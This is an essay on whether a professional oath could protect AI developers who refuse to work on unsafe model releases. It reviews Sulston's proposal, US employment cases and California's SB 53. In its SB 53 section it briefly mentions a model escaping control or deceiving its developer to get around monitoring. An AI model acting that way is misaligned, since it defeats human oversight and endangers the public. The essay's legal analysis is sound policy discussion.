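# Employee protection in a professional oath: could it let AI developers refuse to work on unsafe releases?

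## What Sulston proposed, and what an oath can and cannot do

A professional oath is a public promise about how one will practice a profession. The best known is the Hippocratic oath for doctors. Scientists and philosophers have proposed similar oaths for researchers and engineers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large US scientific society, found sixteen of them from the twentieth century, most from after 1970. People who take these oaths typically promise to avoid harm, be honest, or think about the consequences of their work.

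In 2001 the British biologist John Sulston proposed an oath that would also protect scientists from their employers. Such protection could matter to AI developers who are asked to help release a model they believe is unsafe, whether to customers, the public or the company's own staff, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. A protection clause in an oath or a contract bars an employer from punishing someone for keeping the oath. Its effect depends on whether the employer has a duty to respect it, which Sulston left open.

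### The 2001 proposal

Sulston directed the Sanger Centre, the laboratory near Cambridge that carried out the British share of the Human Genome Project, until September 2000. The publicly funded project had raced against Celera, a private company that planned to charge for access to its data. Sulston worried that exploiting research for profit gives scientists conflicts of interest and leads the public to stop believing them.

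Sulston proposed "a clear professional code of conduct" for individual scientists, which he likened to a Hippocratic oath. It was meant to require qualified scientists to do no harm and to be "wholly truthful" in their "public pronouncements". It was also meant to "protect them from discrimination by employers" who might like them "to be economical with the truth", a British euphemism for misleading people by leaving things out.

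The original source of Sulston's proposal is uncertain. Later accounts place it in the *Biochemical Journal*, but the traceable report is a BBC News item of 30 March 2001, "An oath for scientists?". The original may be *Society and the Human Genome* (2001), which argues for releasing the genome sequence promptly and freely. Its subject and year fit, but its abstract does not mention an oath. At least one abridged copy of the BBC story appears to attribute the words about employers to Ray Spier, a professor of science and engineering ethics at the University of Surrey, who opposed the idea. The words are Sulston's, and *Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath* (Ullah, 2012) credits them to him.

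The protection is narrower than the duty, which covers both harm and truthfulness, while the protection concerns only employers who want scientists to mislead. A chemist whose manager tells her to leave a side effect out of a paper is clearly covered. A colleague who is free to publish everything but refuses to help sell the drug because he thinks it too dangerous may not be, since nobody has asked him to mislead anyone. A clause for AI staff would have to protect people who refuse to work on a release they consider unsafe, as well as people who refuse to mislead.

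Sulston also named a goal without explaining how an oath would achieve it. He did not say who would judge a complaint, what an employer would lose by punishing a scientist, or why a scientist's oath would create any obligation for the employer.

Sulston returned to the subject seven years later in *Science and ethics* (2008), an article for the magazine *The Biochemist*, but left out the oath. He described how hard it is for a junior scientist to accuse the head of the laboratory of falsifying results, calling it "a terrible career decision". He wrote that an investigation should weed out malicious complaints, but that institutions should protect anyone who genuinely reveals malpractice from victimisation. He put much of the blame on institutions. A company owes a duty to its shareholders, so a promising drug can bring pressure to keep quiet about adverse effects or to design trials that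 will come out well. Much the same description fits an AI model and its pre-release tests. Sulston's remedy was "strong policies" to help people detect malpractice and "act effectively when they find it". He did not spell out what the policies should contain, and he discussed protection only for people who speak up, not for those who quietly decline to do the work.

Still, Sulston had moved some way from earlier advocates. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath and wanted whistleblowing to become part of a scientist's ethos. But he treated reprisals as "a price to be paid for one's convictions", while Sulston thought somebody should prevent them. In 2007 David King, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, launched a code of seven principles for scientists, which he hoped would have the same resonance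 as the Hippocratic oath (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Science and Technology Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). Researchers told Pincock, in *Scientists praise new UK ethics code*, that it might help junior scientists blow the whistle on senior ones, though none of the principles places a duty on an employer.

### The case against oaths

Spier objected, saying, "Oaths are not the way ahead." He was then preparing a 20-point code of ethics, a set of written rules that a professional body adopts and that is more detailed than an oath. On protecting employees, he had a point. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of enabling a serious attack. A promise to cause no harm does little to help an employee decide whether to work on it, or a judge decide whether she was right to stop. Both could apply a rule that specifies a test and a pass mark.

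The AAAS had already considered an oath for scientists. At a meeting it held in 2000, participants argued that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did, that people could use it to suppress research, that some scientists would refuse on principle to swear anything, and that the scientific community would never agree on a text. The meeting favoured a "tolerant (but not patronizing) attitude" towards people drafting oaths, and warned of serious risks. The society debated the idea again in San Francisco in February 2001, about a month before the BBC reported Sulston's suggestion. *Science body snubs 'impractical' ethics oath* (Farrar, 2001) reported that the society's committee on scientific freedom and responsibility found an oath neither practical nor useful. The committee's chairman spoke of "tepid interest" among scientists.

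Supporters replied modestly to the complaint that oaths do not change behaviour. In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) wrote that an oath would at least have symbolic value and might set young scientists thinking; he wanted universities to teach ethics courses before they asked anyone to swear. Peter Blair, who ran the research society Sigma Xi, told the San Francisco meeting that the discussions leading to an oath might matter more than the oath. Neither man argued that someone who has sworn will hold out under pressure from a manager. An oath could also make things worse by looking like a safeguard. In *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet*, Dyer (2001) cites the physician Jerome Kassirer's term "pseudoaccountability" for weak rules that give the appearance of high standards. An AI company that invited its staff to swear an oath, publicised the ceremony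 and kept its freedom to dismiss them would fit the description. The objection has much less force against an oath with a working protection clause, because the clause makes it less risky for an employee to act.

The fear of suppression had a precedent in the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, with which Americans had tried to rid universities of socialists. The physicist Irving Lerch, who spoke at the San Francisco meeting, called the results disastrous and warned that an oath could hand control of science to an "authoritarian meritocracy". Rotblat answered that the public can already control science through budgets and restrictive laws, and he thought it far better for scientists to control it themselves. That will not reassure anyone who distrusts the scientists in charge. A better reply, for AI staff, is that the loyalty oaths were a condition of keeping a job, whereas a protection clause would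 take away one of the employer's grounds for dismissal. Lerch's comparison would be fair, however, if a company made the oath compulsory or treated people who declined it as suspect.

As for agreement on content, Vivian Weil, who directed a centre for professional ethics in Illinois, told the same meeting that she had collected 101 existing or proposed codes from groups of scientists and engineers around the world. Lerch added that work one group considers socially constructive is exploitation to another. Both were thinking of a text for all of science. People who prepare AI releases are a far smaller group with a more uniform job, and many of their employers have already published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. An oath could refer to those rules without defining the good of humanity. The weakness is that the company can rewrite its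 framework.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected on different grounds, arguing that scientific knowledge is morally neutral and that ethics enters only when someone applies it to make a product. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn told Ullah much the same, although he conceded that refusing to do weapons research would be fine if everybody joined in. This argument doesn't help an AI company much, since releasing an AI system counts as making a product. Wolpert's other argument is harder to dismiss. He wrote that no group of experts should have the right to make ethical decisions on its own that affect the lives of the public. An employee who blocks a release because of her private view of the risk might seem to be making such a decision.

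Whether she is depends on what her refusal does. If the company can give the task to someone else, she has withdrawn only her own labour, and the company still decides whether to release. If the release cannot go ahead without her signature, her refusal is a veto, at least until the company finds another signatory. A drafter has to choose between protecting the person who refuses and protecting the veto. Wolpert's argument counts mainly against protecting the veto.

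### The employer has promised nothing

The AAAS objections concern what an oath would do to science, but Nigel Albery, an advocate of oaths, raised the problem that matters most to an employee. He belonged to the Institute for Social Invention, a London group whose own oath for scientists, engineers and executives had 18 Nobel laureates among its signatories. *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* (Regan, 2000) quotes him as saying that "probably the most important issue" for gaining acceptance was what happens to people who obey the oath, make a stand and lose their jobs. Albery hoped professional associations would put pressure on employers, and he mentioned a fund to provide work for the scientists concerned.

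He needed such remedies because an oath binds only the person who swears it. If a nurse promises her sister never to work on Sundays, the hospital can still put her on the Sunday shift, because it has not agreed to change her contract. This is true even if the promise is sincere and the whole ward knows about it. Sulston's second aim has the same problem. Scientists can swear to be truthful, but their oath does not commit their employers to leave them alone.

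Even the medical oath, the model in this debate, has little legal force of its own. *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* reports that about 70% of British medical schools use it, while 85% of the public believe their own doctors have taken it. No statute contains it. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, does not require it for a licence, takes no position on it and keeps no record of who has sworn it. The council relies instead on its own published standards, *Good Medical Practice*. If British doctors behave as though they have binding duties, that is at least partly because a regulator with power over their licences has written those duties down. AI developers are not licensed in this way, and no comparable regulator oversees their employers.

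Employment in the United States, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, is at will by default. Either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. An engineer who is fired for keeping her oath therefore has no claim unless a law or promise forbids firing her for that reason. British employers generally do need a fair reason to dismiss established staff, but an employee's refusal to follow a reasonable instruction can be one.

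### Refusing, reporting and resigning

What an employee would need protection for depends on her role in the release. The order of work is broadly similar across companies. Researchers train the model. Evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving its users. Engineers build safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor for misuse, and security for the model's files. Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework and write them up, often in a report published with the model. A senior executive or a small committee decides whether to release the model. If they approve, other engineers load it onto the servers and open access.

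Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday. Its framework requires a test of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The Thursday before, an evaluator discovers that her team ran the test on an earlier version, before further training that may have changed the result. Her manager asks her to sign the statement that testing is complete.

If she declines to sign but carries on with the rest of her job, she is refusing. She may give her manager a reason, but she need not accuse anyone or take the matter further. If she tells the head of safety, a regulator or a newspaper that the test is out of date, she is reporting, whether or not she signs. If she hands in her notice, she is resigning.

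Most whistleblower law protects reporting, because legislators wanted the information to come out. A refusal may bring out no information, and an employer can easily describe it as a failure to do the job. Resigning spares her from signing, but the company loses the person who knew about the test. It also usually leaves her with no dismissal to complain of, although some legal systems make an exception for people whose employers drove them out, and she may forfeit shares she has not yet fully earned. Retaliation chiefly threatens people who mean to stay. It includes dismissal, demotion, loss of equity and any other harm an employer does to someone because of a refusal or a report.

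Sulston's wording fits the evaluator's case if the company publishes the statement, because her manager is then asking her to be economical with the truth in a public pronouncement. It would fit less well if the test were up to date, the result alarming and the published report candid, but the executives were determined to launch anyway. The engineer due to open access to the model on Monday could then object only that the release will do harm. Sulston's wording would protect him less than the evaluator, even though his complaint is more serious.

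### How an employer could come under a duty

For either of them to have a right against the company, something besides the oath has to create it. There are four candidates.

1. A court could make the rule. In many US states an at-will employee may sue if the reason for her dismissal offends a clear public policy, which lawyers call the public policy exception. Judges also sometimes read a duty into a contract although nobody wrote it down, which makes it an implied term. An employee could argue that her professional oath is evidence of such a policy or such a term; a doctor relied on the Hippocratic oath in this way in the New Jersey case of Pierce v. Ortho.

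2. A legislature could pass a statute that forbids retaliation. The oath would then matter only if the statute mentioned it, or if it helped to show that the employee had acted in good faith.

3. A professional body could adopt the oath and stand behind members who keep it. Its direct power is over the members, so an employer would have to take notice only if it needed them, for example because the law required a licensed person to approve a release.

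4. The employer could sign a contract. The protection clause would then be a promise by the company itself, and an employee could enforce it like her salary.

The contract is the only one of the four that needs the company's consent. A willing company could adopt one without waiting for a court ruling, legislation or the creation of a profession. An employee of an unwilling company has to rely on the other three, and US courts have already faced the question of whether an oath can help her do that.

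## Whether courts will enforce an oath against an employer

In 1980 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had refused to continue developing a drug because she thought the Hippocratic oath forbade it. But the court used her case to give at-will employees a new right to sue, and it accepted that a profession's code of ethics could sometimes support a claim. An AI developer who refused to work on a release because of an oath would be making much the same argument, so the reasons Pierce lost are important. Some professionals have since done better, mostly because they had a firmer legal basis than an oath.

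### The doctor and the saccharin

Pierce joined Ortho Pharmaceutical in 1971 and by 1973 was running one of the three main sections of its medical research department. She had signed a secrecy agreement but no fixed-term contract, so her employment was at will. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on the team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and old people.

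The proposed formula contained saccharin, an artificial sweetener that Pierce feared might cause cancer. Kole (1979) wrote for a lower appeal court in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation* that the concentration was apparently 44 times what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, allowed in a 12-ounce soft drink. One of Ortho's experts knew of no preparation that contained so much. But there seems to have been no official limit on saccharin in medicines.

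On 6 March the whole team agreed that the formula, which was apparently already on sale in Europe, was unsuitable for the United States. Developing a version with less saccharin would take about three months. Later that month, under pressure from management, everyone except Pierce agreed to proceed with the existing formula. Ortho would next prepare an application to the FDA to test it on people. Pierce objected in a memo in April. On 9 May she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, also a doctor, that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose others.

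At a meeting on 16 June, Pasquale criticised Pierce's competence, productivity and sense of responsibility, which he had not done before, and told her that management considered her unfit for promotion. Ortho did not fire her or cut her pay, but she took what he said as a demotion. She resigned the next day in a letter that did not mention loperamide, then sued.

The trial judge thought Ortho might have driven Pierce to resign, but he threw out her claim because her job was at will. Kole's appeals court ordered a full trial. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one, so no court established whether her resignation amounted to a dismissal. *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Pollock, 1980), the majority opinion, assumed in her favour that it did, and that the loperamide dispute was the only cause.

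### A new rule, and why it did not help her

Pollock held that an employer may not dismiss an employee, even one employed at will, for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". This is New Jersey's version of the public policy exception. An employee dismissed for such a refusal can sue for breach of an implied term in her contract. She can also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, where a court can add punitive damages.

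The mandate can come from statutes, regulations or court decisions, and "in certain instances" from a professional code of ethics. Pollock accepted that professionals have a special duty to follow their professions' recognised codes, which may oblige them to refuse work their employers want done. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count, and an employee's personal morals never do. The employee has to identify a specific expression of public policy, or a judge may dismiss the case without a trial.

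Pierce could cite only the oath, and relied on the passage in which doctors promise to treat patients according to their ability and judgment "and never do harm to anyone". Pollock found this too general to forbid research that involved no tests on people and could not lead to any without the government's approval. Ortho had not yet applied for that approval. Once it did, the FDA would have 30 days to stop the tests, so in Pollock's view Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing the research. He wrote that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing anyway.

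Pierce's own evidence weakened her case at least as much. She had testified that she didn't know whether the formula was unsafe and that the question was "controversial". She also accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his opinion, and her lawyer told the court that she would not ask a jury to decide whether the formula was dangerous. The judges therefore had two doctors who disagreed and no legal reason to prefer either of them.

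Pollock found support in Geary v. United States Steel, a Pennsylvania case from 1974. Geary, a salesman, told his managers that a new product was defective and dangerous, and the company dismissed him. The Pennsylvania court saw only a dispute about the product's merits. It found that public policy didn't stop a company from dismissing someone who was not qualified to make technical judgments and had made "a nuisance of himself". An AI evaluator is better placed than Geary because testing models is her job, but Pierce lost even though she was the only doctor on her team.

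In another New Jersey case, O'Sullivan v. Mallon, an X-ray technician said her employer had dismissed her for refusing to insert catheters, which the law did not allow technicians to do. The judge let her claim proceed. Her argument was easier because performing the procedure would have been illegal for her, so she did not have to show that it was dangerous.

Pollock also worried about the effects of a win for Pierce, writing that "chaos would result" if a single doctor could decide by her own conscience whether a research project should continue. He added that the ruling did not restrict an employee's right to refuse work she considered unethical, but she had no right to keep her job afterwards unless the refusal rested on a clear mandate of public policy.

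### Justice Pashman's answer

Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had the chance to use it. He had much the better argument about the majority's fear of chaos. Pierce had never claimed the power to stop work on loperamide. She wanted only to keep her position without taking part, and Ortho gave her work to other people and carried on.

Pashman also named four detailed codes that could have supplied the clear mandate. Two were the 1964 and 1975 versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people. The others were the American Medical Association's guidelines on clinical research and the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in a trial of Nazi doctors. These codes go well beyond a promise not to do harm. Under the 1975 Declaration, for example, doctors should not take part in a study unless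 they are satisfied that its hazards are predictable, and should stop if the hazards outweigh the benefits.

Pollock replied that Pierce had not relied on any of these codes. Pashman thought this unfair, since the court had only just announced the rule that made them relevant, and Pierce's complaint had mentioned the ethical standards that governed her as a physician. But the codes might not have helped her, because they cover experiments on people and she had refused at an earlier stage. Some of them also leave the decision to the doctor's own judgment, so even a detailed code can fail to settle a disagreement like the one between Pierce and Pasquale.

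Pashman doubted that FDA officials would even know a safer formula was possible. He asked whether Pierce should have waited until somebody put the first infant in front of her. Pollock said the harm did not have to be imminent for an employee to refuse. He said it mattered more that Pierce had never claimed that preparing the application was itself unethical.

### The BART engineers

Five years before the Pierce ruling, a professional society tried to persuade a California court to protect engineers through an implied term. The case concerned Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco whose trains were meant to run automatically. The engineer Stephen Unger writes in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that the three men worked for BART and had become alarmed at how badly the control system's development was going. Hjortsvang had been writing memos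 about it since 1969, and in one he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours.

Their managers did little, so late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who made the controversy public. The board backed management in February 1972. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix, and on 3 March told the engineers to resign or be fired. The three refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without written reasons. That October, three weeks after the line opened, the control system failed and a train ran past the end of Fremont station, injuring several passengers. An investigation for the state legislature and several other studies broadly confirmed what the engineers had said.

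They sued for $885,000. On 9 January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief with the court. Without addressing the facts of the case, IEEE argued that every engineer's contract includes an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for doing so breaks the contract. A ruling to that effect would have made a sentence in engineers' codes of ethics legally binding on their employers. IEEE later drew back from supporting engineers in this way.

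No court ever ruled on it. Shortly after the IEEE filed its brief, BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. They were short of money and unsure of winning, partly because they had falsely denied being behind Helix's intervention when management asked. The lie was understandable, but a jury might not have sympathised, and lying would be worse for somebody who had sworn an oath to be truthful. An employee in this position would do better to decline to answer.

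The BART engineers had also reported a danger, and none of them had refused work. Even if they had won, their case would not have established whether the implied term protected an employee who refused work, as Pierce did.

### A toxicologist and an industry guideline

Myron Mehlman did win, and on a large scale. He was Mobil's chief toxicologist, based in New Jersey. In September 1989, he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary, and one of them mentioned that their regular petrol contained more than 5% benzene, which can cause leukaemia. Mehlman said this was far too dangerous. When the manager objected that refitting the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars, Mehlman told him to reduce the benzene or stop selling the petrol.

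Mobil suspended him the day after he got home and fired him in November. The company said this was because he had used its staff and money to help his wife's publishing business. The jury didn't believe this was the real reason and awarded him about $6.9 million, half of it in punitive damages. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (Stein, 1998), the same court that had decided Pierce's case upheld the award by four votes to two.

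Mehlman sued under New Jersey's whistleblower statute, which built on the Pierce ruling and also requires a clear mandate of public policy. No Japanese law then banned petrol with that much benzene. The court found its mandate mainly in a guideline limiting benzene to less than 5%, issued by the Japanese Petroleum Association, a trade body to which Mobil's subsidiary belonged. Stein accepted a private guideline because the association's members considered themselves obliged to follow it, so it worked much like a government regulation, and because it reflected a scientific consensus. Mobil had not disputed that consensus at trial and had argued only that its petrol was within the limit.

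Justice O'Hern, dissenting, thought the majority had confused company policy with public policy. He wrote that Mobil's agreement to follow a guideline showed what Mobil had decided to do, and that he was not sure he wanted Mobil setting the country's public policy. He thought Mehlman, like Pierce, might have been right, but that neither one's employer had done anything that public policy clearly prohibited at the time.

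This is probably the most useful of the New Jersey cases for AI staff, because a safety framework is also a private rule about what is too dangerous to sell. But Mehlman had also put Mobil's own product safety policy in evidence, and the majority did not rest its decision on that. Stein stressed that the guideline itself counted for more than Mobil's agreement to it. One company's framework would therefore be weak evidence of public policy. A specific limit that the leading AI companies had all adopted and treated as binding would be much stronger evidence, especially if nobody seriously disputed the science behind it.

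Codes of ethics have had mixed results in New Jersey, and none of the cases discussed here shows an employee succeeding on a code alone. Mehlman belonged to the Society of Toxicology, but the trial judge kept its code out of evidence, although he let Mehlman's lawyer mention it in his closing speech. One earlier decision that Stein reviewed involved Kalman, a pharmacist who said his employer had dismissed him for refusing to close the pharmacy on a public holiday and for reporting the plan to the state pharmacy board. The court let him sue based on his profession's code, but it also cited a statute and regulations. Warthen, a nurse who refused to give dialysis to a terminally ill patient, lost because the court attributed her refusal to her own moral, medical and philosophical objections.

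### New York's exception for lawyers

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has refused to adopt the public policy exception. It has allowed one kind of claim, based on an implied contract term, in Wieder v. Skala (1992), which Cardozo School of Law's *Case Sequence* (2019) reprints. Wieder, a junior lawyer at a law firm, discovered that a colleague had lied to him and to several clients. He insisted that the partners report the colleague to the disciplinary committee, as the profession's rules required. They did so reluctantly, berated Wieder for insisting, and fired him a few months later.

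The court had rejected similar claims before. In 1983 it ruled against Murphy, who said his company had dismissed him for reporting that accounts were false, because a promise not to fire him would contradict the employer's right to end an at-will job. In 1987 it ruled against Sabetay, who said his employer had dismissed him for refusing to take part in tax avoidance schemes and slush funds. Sabetay's defeat is a bad sign for AI developers, because judge-made law in New York did not protect him even though he had refused to do something he described as illegal.

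The judges decided that Wieder's case was different. Practising law was the whole purpose of his job, and he and the firm both had to follow the profession's rules. He could have lost his licence if he had kept quiet. Lawyers also regulate themselves, which depends on their reporting misconduct. So when the firm hired him, both sides must have understood that they would practise law ethically, and a term to that effect supported the purpose of the contract. The court warned that not every rule in the lawyers' code would become a contract term. It had to assume that Wieder's allegations were true, so it ruled only that he could pursue his claim.

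Lawyers have since used the exception for refusals too. Pospis Law's *Lawyer's Wrongful Termination Suit Survives Under Narrow Public Policy Exception* (2012) describes a lawyer who said his firm had dismissed him for refusing to sign a false statement for use in a case. The judge found enough evidence to let the claim proceed. The lawyer's position was close to that of the AI evaluator with the out-of-date test, except that he and his employer were both lawyers.

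That exception was decisive in the case of Sheila Horn, a doctor in the medical department of the New York Times. Horn said managers had told her to hand over employees' medical records without their consent, and to mislead employees about whether their injuries were work-related. She refused to hand over the records. In 1999 the newspaper abolished her post in a reorganisation, which she called a pretext. A lower appeal court took her side. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court said that employers hire doctors, like lawyers, to practise a profession in which ethical duties are central.

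The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2003. Judge Read wrote that Horn, unlike Wieder, had used her skills as part of corporate management. She accepted that confidentiality was important, but said doctors do not use that rule to police one another. Most importantly, Horn and the newspaper were not engaged in a "common professional enterprise". The rules Horn cited applied to her but not to a newspaper, so the court would not treat them as implied terms of her employment contract.

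Nine years later the same court ruled against Joseph Sullivan, the chief compliance officer of a hedge fund, in a case Cardozo School of Law also reprints. Sullivan said the fund had fired him for confronting its chief executive about improper trades. Federal rules required the fund to have a compliance officer, and it had its own code of ethics. But Sullivan held four other titles and did not work among fellow compliance officers who regulated themselves as a profession. The chief judge dissented, warning that compliance officers would now learn to keep quiet. An AI company's head of safety, who may well have other duties and answers to executives outside her field, seems to be in much the same position as Sullivan.

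In 1982 the court had let an employee called Weiner sue his employer for breaking a handbook promise to dismiss people only for "just and sufficient cause". In New York, then, a promise in a staff handbook has given an employee stronger grounds to sue than a doctor's professional duty has.

### What California accepts

California matters most for AI staff because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Its courts recognise the public policy exception, but Arabian (1994), in *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court (Rose)*, restated that the policy must be fundamental, benefit the public at large and have a clear basis in the state's constitution or statutes. New Jersey also accepts codes of ethics as a source of public policy.

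Andrew Rose had been an in-house lawyer at General Dynamics, a defence company, for 14 years when it fired him. He said the real reasons included his investigation of drug use among the workforce and his advice that the company's pay policy might be illegal. The company replied that a client may dismiss its lawyer at any time. The California Supreme Court agreed that the company could dismiss him, but held that it might have to pay damages. An in-house lawyer can sue if his employer dismisses him for obeying a mandatory rule of professional ethics, provided he can prove his case without revealing the client's secrets. The court reasoned that a lawyer with only one client is under unusual pressure to bend the rules, and so has an especially strong claim to protection.

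A lawyer faces a harder test if his profession's rules merely permitted what he did than if they required it. Under that test, which Alexi quotes from the opinion, the court must ask whether an employee who was not a lawyer could have sued over the same conduct, and whether some statute or ethical rule allowed the lawyer to depart from his usual duty of confidentiality. An oath that merely permits its members to refuse work therefore gives them a weaker claim than a rule that requires them to refuse.

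A mandatory duty can weaken an employee's legal protection, as an Illinois case shows. Balla, the chief lawyer of a company that distributed dialysis machines, objected to the sale of defective ones, and the company fired him. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that the firing violated public policy but would not let him sue. One of its reasons was that his professional rules already required him to report the danger, so the public didn't need him to be able to sue. Arabian rightly rejected this reasoning. People are less likely to do their duty if they will lose their jobs for it, even when the duty is clearly written.

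In a later case about a worker at an aircraft parts maker, *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (Chin, 1998), the majority accepted federal aviation safety regulations as a source of policy because they carried out the aims of a statute. That slightly widens the list of accepted sources, but it does not add private codes. The professional rules that helped Rose bind every California lawyer, and an oath that a group of AI researchers wrote for themselves has no comparable status. Under this judge-made rule, the researchers would need to find a law that the release would break. Labor Code section 1102.5 offers a separate, statutory route.

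### An AI developer's oath in court

Suppose AI developers swear this oath: "I will not help to release a model that I believe to be unsafe." An engineer assigned to release a new model finds its test results alarming. He refuses, citing the oath, and his employer fires him.

A judge would want to know the source of the engineer's rule. The Hippocratic oath failed in court even though it is among the best-known ethical texts in the world. A new oath taken by some of the people in a young field would have a weaker claim unless a recognised professional body had adopted it, and even then it would probably count only in states that follow New Jersey. It would help the engineer that the oath exists to protect the public, because nobody could dismiss it as a rule for the benefit of AI developers.

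The wording would not protect him, because "unsafe" is about as general as "harm" and does not identify any act that he must refuse. A drafter might include "that I believe" to protect people who are sincere but mistaken, but the phrase weakens the oath further by resting the whole promise on the engineer's own conscience, which Pollock refused to protect. New Jersey's whistleblower statute does protect a reasonable belief, but a judge must still find that a public policy exists, and the employee's belief cannot establish that.

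The engineer also faces executives who have read the same results and think the risk is acceptable. Unless he can show that they are plainly wrong, his case looks like Pierce's. He should at least avoid her concession and bring expert evidence that the model is dangerous. Mehlman benefited greatly because Mobil never defended high levels of benzene, whereas an AI company would certainly defend its model.

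The evaluator whose manager wants her to sign off the out-of-date test is in a stronger position, because her refusal doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. It depends on truthfulness, which concerned Sulston and which courts are readiest to enforce. The records will show which version the team tested, and a reasonable colleague could not call the statement true. Pollock quoted a legal scholar's example of an engineer who must falsify data or lose his job. If the company means to give the statement to customers or a government agency, she may also be able to cite laws against deceiving them. She would have a reasonable claim in New Jersey, and one in California if she could find a statute that fits.

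Both of them would probably lose in New York, because neither has a licence at stake and their employer is a technology company, not a firm of fellow professionals bound by the same rules. They might argue that the company shared the duty because it had endorsed the oath, but Sullivan's fund also had a code of ethics, and a company willing to take on the duty could put it in the contract.

An employee with a good legal claim must still prove that she was dismissed for her refusal, and employers usually give another reason. Mobil accused Mehlman of misusing its resources, the New York Times cited a reorganisation, and Pasquale found fault with Pierce's work. Cases can also take years. Mehlman's reached its final ruling on liability more than eight years after Mobil fired him, and Wieder waited over four years just to learn that he could sue for breach of contract. Employees who win receive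 money, long after the release they objected to.

### The missing regulator

AI companies in the United States can generally release a model without the kind of official approval that a new drug needs, which helps an employee in one respect. Pollock could say that Pierce's work would harm nobody, because the FDA had yet to decide. That reasoning doesn't apply to the engineer who opens access on Monday. Customers will be using the model within minutes, and if the company publishes the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot get them back. He is refusing at the last point when anyone can prevent the harm. Researchers who refuse to train a model months earlier are closer to Pierce's position, since the company may yet test, fix or drop it.

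But a regulator also produces decisions that an employee can cite. If the FDA had rejected the saccharin formula and Ortho had tested it anyway, Pierce would probably have won. The engineer has no such rejection to show the judge, and no official standard for how much help with a cyberattack, say, makes a model too dangerous to release. A cautious judge might conclude that legislators have left the decision to companies and that a court should not take it away from them.

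The loss is probably greater than the gain. Pollock said that harm need not be imminent, which helps the engineer answer the argument that the harm was not imminent, but imminence was never a formal requirement. Courts do require a clear mandate of public policy, which is much harder to find where no authority has set a standard. Mehlman's case shows that an industry can supply that standard by setting its own limit. A legislature could do so more reliably by requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks, because an employee who refused to help break one could then cite the statute. Without either, the engineer would probably lose in all three states, even if he turned out to be right about the model.

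## What current law protects, and whether it covers refusal

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An older California statute forbids employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Together, these laws give the evaluator with the out-of-date test a far better claim than her oath would, but they do little for the engineer who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous.

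Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report a breach of the law, and very few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be. OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained about this gap in their Right to Warn letter of 2024. Legislators have since narrowed the gap for people who report a danger, but much less for people who refuse to work on a dangerous model. The main exception is a New York statute that applies to every industry.

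An employee's rights usually depend on where she works, so two people assigned to the same release can have quite different protection.

### Reporting a danger in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter rules apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill's employment provisions cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An employee who evaluates models for these risks qualifies, but an engineer who opens access to the model probably doesn't.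 The provisions do not mention contractors.

The evaluator can report that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's own rules. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" it, so she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate, but she isn't protected if she tells a newspaper.

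A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

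These forms exclude some obvious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which discusses an early draft of SB 53, gives the example of a model that offers terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. The final Act does not cover that either, no matter how many people might die. The Act also seems to exclude a model that helps human hackers attack a hospital, as long as the hackers direct the attack.

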